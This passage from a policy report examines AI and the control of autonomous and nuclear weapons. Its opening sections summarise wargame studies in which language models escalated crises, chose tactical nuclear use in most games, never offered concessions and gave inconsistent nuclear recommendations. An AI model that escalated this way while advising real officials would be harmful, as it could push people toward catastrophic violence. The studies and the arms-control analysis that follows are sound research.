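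The researchers scored each action from −2, for a step that reduced tension, to 60, for a nuclear attack. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days in any scenario. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions. The share was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in any scenario. All five models also tended to build up their armed forces, even though they could choose to disarm.

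These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept. They suggested that the models might have learned from scholarship that focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down, but did not test this.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a two-player game in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear power. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had made the move.

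In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often weapons were used, because the levels above it include threats of a larger strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents turned less extreme nuclear moves into full-scale attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

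GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it held back and lost every game against the other models. With one, it won six games out of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other features. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the model's computing time, so the result concerns the prospect of losing by a certain date more than the pressure of having only seconds to decide.

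*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country that the model was advising. Each model answered every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

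The two studies are hard to compare. Payne's models faced a rival's moves over many turns, and every game ended with a winner, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with a short list of answers. Seemingly small design choices could therefore account for much of the gap between 95% of games and under 2% of answers, apart from any differences between the models.

When a model was asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with about 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the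 possibility of a nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

### What simulations can show

A simulation can reveal a failure that designers had not thought of and show whether one change in a crisis alters the simulated outcome. It cannot give the probability of a real war, because leaders in these games risk no real lives and the researchers decide in advance which moves exist. For example, Jensen and colleagues asked some arms-control questions that offered only cooperation or refusal, which left out reciprocity. When they repeated the questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, 14 of 24 answers were "none of the above", and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

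The studies also lack a good comparison with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, but they cite an earlier experiment on a crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The harm a model could do would depend on whether officials followed its advice, as a tired one might, and experiments in which models play alone cannot measure that risk.

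The most useful result for lawmakers may be how unstable the models' answers were. National law could require an army to ask a model the same question many times, in different words, before letting it advise commanders. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a model that only gives advice, and neither would a promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

None of these experiments compared a crisis under a legal limit with the same crisis without one. Researchers could run a game such as RAND's many times with human players and require approval of each attack in half of the runs. In another version, they could let one side secretly break the rule. The results would still depend on the scenario, but they would show whether the delay for approval gave players time to stop a mistake or let the side that cheated fire first.

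## Can rules restrain powers that refuse a binding treaty?

Rules meant to calm a crisis between great powers do little unless those powers follow them. In November 2026 the United States and Russia would not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. States that want a treaty can write one without them or look for limits they will accept. Governments have tried both approaches with other weapons.

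### Bans written without the strongest armies

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited other governments to write a ban outside the convention, where no state had a veto, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a 2006 CCW conference could not agree to negotiate on them. Governments adopted that ban in May 2008. Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

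Most members of the mine and cluster munition treaties have kept their promises. By late 2025, members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Mines Action Canada knows of no confirmed case in which a member of the cluster munition convention used, made or transferred the weapons after joining. But these states chose to join, so the conduct of states that stayed out is a better test of the bans' influence.

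Several of those states still use both weapons. Russia and Myanmar laid antipersonnel mines extensively between mid-2024 and late 2025, and Iran and North Korea reportedly laid them along their borders. DanChurchAid lists confirmed use of cluster munitions by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reported that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the mine treaty, though the Syrian figure rose mainly because people returned to land that was already contaminated.

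The mine ban seems to have had more influence on production. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The Monitor's 2025 list has 12 makers and possible makers outside the treaty, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing mines. Egypt and Israel stopped production without joining the treaty. A treaty can end production without changing a government's mind, because a factory that loses its export customers may not be worth running for one army's orders. Russia's army, however, is large enough to keep its factories busy.

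Governments almost stopped exporting antipersonnel mines too, but exports have resumed. The United States announced two deliveries to Ukraine in late 2024, and Iran has advertised mines for sale. Governments transfer cluster munitions more freely. North Korea appears to have supplied them to Russia, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that the United States and Turkey plan to send them to Ukraine. States still hold millions of antipersonnel mines, according to a UN human rights report summarised in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). The Monitor does its research for the campaigns behind both bans. Its counts may be too low because it cannot see secret factories or minefields.

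### Banks and arms makers

In 2016 the American company Textron stopped making the last cluster bomb still produced in the United States. It told investors that official approval for foreign sales had become hard to get. A few months earlier the Obama administration had held back a shipment to Saudi Arabia, whose air force was bombing Yemen. Textron gave up little by stopping, because it also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters.

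Restrictions on investment in cluster munitions began before the 2008 convention, so the treaty cannot have been their original cause. Norway's state pension fund began excluding makers of the weapons in 2005, and Belgium outlawed investment in them in 2007. The treaty did give later laws a common definition of the banned weapon, and about ten more countries passed bans on investment.

This pressure has proved reversible. Companies stopped making cluster munitions when orders were few, but at least one country returned to the business when a large customer appeared. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor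 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

Investors would find it harder to avoid autonomous weapons than cluster bombs, which have identifiable makers and no civilian use. The software that lets a drone pick out a soldier may be adapted from an open-source program and run on a commercial chip, and the company that sells the drone may also sell a version that waits for an operator's command.

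### American landmine policy since 1992

American presidents have repeatedly changed U.S. policy on antipersonnel mines without joining the treaty. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service, the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stopped exports |
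| 1996 | Clinton | Gave up mines that never switch themselves off, except in Korea, and backed a worldwide ban |
| 2014 | Obama | Ended production and purchases, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allowed production and use again |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored the limits and promised to work towards joining the treaty |
| 2024 | Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Lifted the ban on use outside Korea |

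The treaty influenced some of these decisions. Biden's 2022 policy committed the Pentagon to look for equipment and tactics that would let the United States join it, which the Pentagon would have had no reason to do without a treaty. But the influence depended on who was president, and even Biden set his policy aside when Ukraine needed mines.

On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo ending Biden's limits on land mines. According to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, he called mines a "force multiplier" and wanted to lift all geographic limits on them. But the memo also orders American forces to follow the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States has ratified. They may scatter antipersonnel mines from a distance only if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves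 and ordinary detectors can find them.

A modest binding rule thus survived a change of government that ended a more ambitious voluntary one. The United States gives up little by keeping it, since the mines it prefers already deactivate themselves, and nobody can tell whether Hegseth would have kept a more restrictive rule. American forces' conduct since then is also unclear. The 2026 edition of the Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, cites visual evidence that they may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The CCW protocol covers antivehicle mines, although the 1997 treaty does not. The White House has refused to comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

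### The countries that left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty, the largest loss of members by any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five cited the threat from Russia. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munition convention, in March 2025. The other four had never joined it.

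UN News (2025) reported that Ukraine defends its suspension of the mine treaty by arguing that a state may set aside some duties while fighting an international war, a position the Monitor disputes. Ukraine now makes antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones, and drops some of them from drones. It had also never finished destroying its old stock, a task due by June 2010.

The five countries have not yet gained many mines by leaving. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, and production may start at the end of 2026. Russia has not invaded any of the five since they left, but it did not invade them while they were members either. Nobody can yet say whether the mines will deter or slow an attack.

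The best available evidence comes from Ukraine, and it is thin. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cited military analysts who thought that abandoning the ban could help slow Russian advances. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, which opposes mines, replied that nobody had produced data during Poland's withdrawal to show that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. According to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, military experts credit whole belts of defences instead. The treaty also lets members keep antivehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand, so leaving it adds only mines that a victim triggers. These might still matter, since they stop infantry from clearing a path for tanks. A government could reasonably leave without proof, since waiting for it would mean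 having no mines ready when a war began, but the security case for leaving is still a guess.

Some of the harm from these exits is easier to see. Poland's order equals more than a quarter of all the mines that treaty members have ever destroyed, and Polish officials have talked of exporting some to allies. But the exits have not spread beyond Russia's neighbours. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reported that forty-seven countries condemned Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition convention, and Vanuatu joined six months later. Lebanon joined the mine treaty while it was in the middle of a conflict.

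An autonomous weapons treaty that Russia did not join would face the same strain in the same countries. A clause like Article 7 of the CCW, which frees members from the rules against an enemy that has not joined, would remove only part of that strain. If the treaty also banned production, Poland could lawfully use the prohibited weapons against Russia but would not have any.

### Ships that kept their distance

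In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, sometimes collided, and aimed guns at one another. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It is legally binding but does not limit how many weapons either side has. It requires ships to keep clear of the other navy's formations, forbids mock attacks, and sets signals to warn that submarines are exercising nearby. Officers from the two navies agreed to meet every year to review complaints.

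American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain some of the decline, but the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended most other military contacts. There were still breaches, though neither government left the agreement. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed and where Washington asserted a right of passage.

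In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this rule was easy to keep because a captain gained little by harassing the other navy, which saw any breach at once and could respond in kind the same day.

Similar agreements have worked less well where the two sides wanted different things. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, yet CNAS notes that incidents have continued. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast, so it has less reason to make their operations there safer.

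India and China agreed on measures for their disputed border, including limits on firearms. These did not prevent the clashes of 2020, in which at least 20 Indian soldiers died, but the two sides generally fought without guns, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down. Such rules can make a confrontation less violent even when they fail to prevent it.

### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

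On 27 September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching Soviet steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads from service. The treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991 took nine years to negotiate.

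Both leaders had strong reasons to move quickly. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread among its republics. Bush had little military use left for nuclear artillery shells in Germany. The cuts required little sacrifice, though each government might have moved more slowly if it had not expected the other to follow.

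The two sides had moved quickly, without agreeing on inspections or final numbers. When the United States later complained that Russia had not finished its cuts, it therefore had no procedure for proving the charge and no treaty to invoke. Parallel pledges worked well for removing weapons that neither side wanted, but they gave the United States little leverage over Russia once it valued those weapons again.

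### Why states choose one form or the other

The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that agreements can be more or less "hard", depending on whether their rules are legally binding, how precisely the rules are worded, and whether governments let a court or other body interpret them. A hard agreement makes a promise more believable, because breaking it has worse consequences. It also takes longer to negotiate and takes more freedom away from governments, a loss of freedom that Abbott and Snidal expect to be especially great in matters of national security. A softer agreement suits governments that can't foresee how a rule will affect them, and lets strong and weak states compromise.

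Their argument gives the United States and Russia a reason to refuse a binding limit on autonomous weapons even if neither plans to break it. The technology changes every few months, and neither country knows what it will need in 2035. But their argument also shows that a limit can be precise without being binding. The 1991 pledges had no legal force, yet they named the types of weapon each side would remove. The understanding between Trump and Xi is neither precise nor legally binding, but the two governments could make it precise without the Senate's consent.

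Abbott and Snidal explain how governments choose between soft and hard agreements, but not how well those agreements work. A soft agreement may be a step towards a harder one, or a way for a reluctant government to end the discussion. The promised instrument on autonomous weapons could be either.

### Rules for encounters between machines

In a 2021 paper, CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", and Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper, renewed the idea in 2026. The agreement would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces, have governments share information about deployments in disputed areas, and provide a hotline for incidents. CNAS thinks it could work without legal force as long as the rules were written down. Horowitz suggests building on American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents. In China, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel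 in the army, recommended confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020, citing the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

Suppose an agreement required every uncrewed patrol boat to do four things:

1. Stay 500 metres away from the other side's ships.
2. Broadcast a radio signal identifying itself as uncrewed.
3. Fire only after someone has fired at it.
4. Return to port after 12 hours without contact from its operators.

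A rival could check the first three rules from outside with radar, a radio receiver and cameras. The return rule would be harder to check, but it addresses a danger CNAS raises. Leaders who agree to a ceasefire can't recall a machine that is out of contact, so it may keep fighting. Armies had this problem long before AI. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because news of the peace treaty had not reached them.

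CNAS calls the rule against firing first a "shoot-second posture" and suggests that a country could declare it alone. If every country adopted it, no machine would start a fight by design. The rule would still need a cap on automatic return fire to keep a stray shot from escalating.

Other ideas in the CNAS paper have clearer weaknesses. States could mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, but they could also lie, for example by marking a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to scare rivals away. They could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are disputed, and a government that stayed out might seem to be giving up its claim. Publishing methods for testing military AI could reduce accidents but could also help a rival build weapons that work.

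An incidents agreement would also do little once a war began. A navy gains almost nothing from a collision in peacetime, but in wartime it gains a great deal by attacking first and at close range, as German submarines did. The agreement would address a machine's mistake in the South China Sea, not Russian drones attacking soldiers in Ukraine.

### The choices after Geneva

Supporters of a treaty could now act outside the CCW, as Løvold urges, while the CCW's experts continue their work and Washington and Beijing build on what their presidents agreed.

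| | Treaty written outside the CCW | Consensus text inside the CCW | US–China understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States that ratify it, probably without the United States, Russia and Israel | States that accept it, if it becomes a protocol; otherwise nobody | Two governments, politically |
| What it limits | Possibly all autonomous weapons that target people, including making and selling them | Probably little beyond existing law | Nuclear decisions and "major" military actions |
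| What could go wrong | Members next to Russia leave, and the largest armies ignore it | Armies treat its gaps as permission | Each side reads the words its own way, or a new leader drops them |

Each option would cover different cases. If a Russian drone in Ukraine chose which soldier to attack, a treaty that Russia had not joined would not forbid it, and neither would an agreement between the United States and China. A consensus text might apply, but Russia would have helped to write it and could argue that an officer exercised enough control by choosing the area. If an American and a Chinese patrol boat fired on each other by mistake, only the understanding between those two countries offers a starting point for rules. If a company in a member state sold autonomous drones to a militia, a treaty written outside the CCW could make the sale a crime, as the treaties on mines and cluster munitions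 do for those weapons.

Canada and Norway each had a treaty within two years of taking negotiations outside the CCW, but these precedents are less encouraging about influencing powers that refuse to join. Antipersonnel mines were losing value to the American army in the 1990s, whereas its new Autonomous Warfare Command exists to use more autonomous weapons. The argument that mines maim children long after a war also has no close equivalent for a drone that crashes or runs out of battery within an hour.

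Moving elsewhere could also split the talks. CNAS warned that a dispute over details might lead countries to set up rival forums, as happened with cyber weapons, where several parallel discussions produced little. South Africa raised a similar fear about autonomous weapons in September. The split over landmines did no obvious harm. The United States, Russia, China and India accepted the CCW's 1996 protocol, more than 160 other countries accepted the total ban, and many of those belong to both. Separate agreements can coexist when each covers states that the others can't reach. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, recommends a similar mixture for AI weapons, with narrow bans on the most dangerous uses, non-binding technical standards and national laws.

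### Whether a weak text lowers the standard

Critics of the consensus route worry that a weak text could do more harm than none. A November draft proposed an instrument that would mainly codify existing law, and the experts' report left out any duty to use only reliable and predictable weapons. If the final instrument did both, a government accused of fielding an erratic drone could argue that all the CCW's parties had written down what the law requires and had not included reliability.

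Neither a new CCW protocol nor a non-binding document could repeal states' other duties under the law of war. Article 2 of the convention provides that nothing in it or its protocols detracts from those duties. But lawyers consider the parties' later agreements when they interpret a treaty. Military lawyers reviewing a new weapon might also find it easier to work through a short agreed list than to determine what older, more general rules imply. The standard applied in practice could therefore fall without any change in the law.

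In 2011, the United States backed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones under certain conditions. It would have been the first binding limit on cluster munitions for several of the countries with the largest stocks. About 50 states rejected it, mostly because it would have given legal approval to weapons that the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions already banned. The 2008 convention kept its authority, but the United States remained free to send Ukraine any cluster munitions, including ones the protocol would have banned.

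That trade-off would be different for autonomous weapons, because there is no stronger treaty yet for a weak text to undercut. Supporters of a ban could accept a modest protocol if it repeated Article 2 in plain words, stated that its list of duties was incomplete, and left members free to adopt stricter rules among themselves. The United States and Russia would have little reason to object to the first two conditions, since both countries maintain that existing law already covers these weapons.
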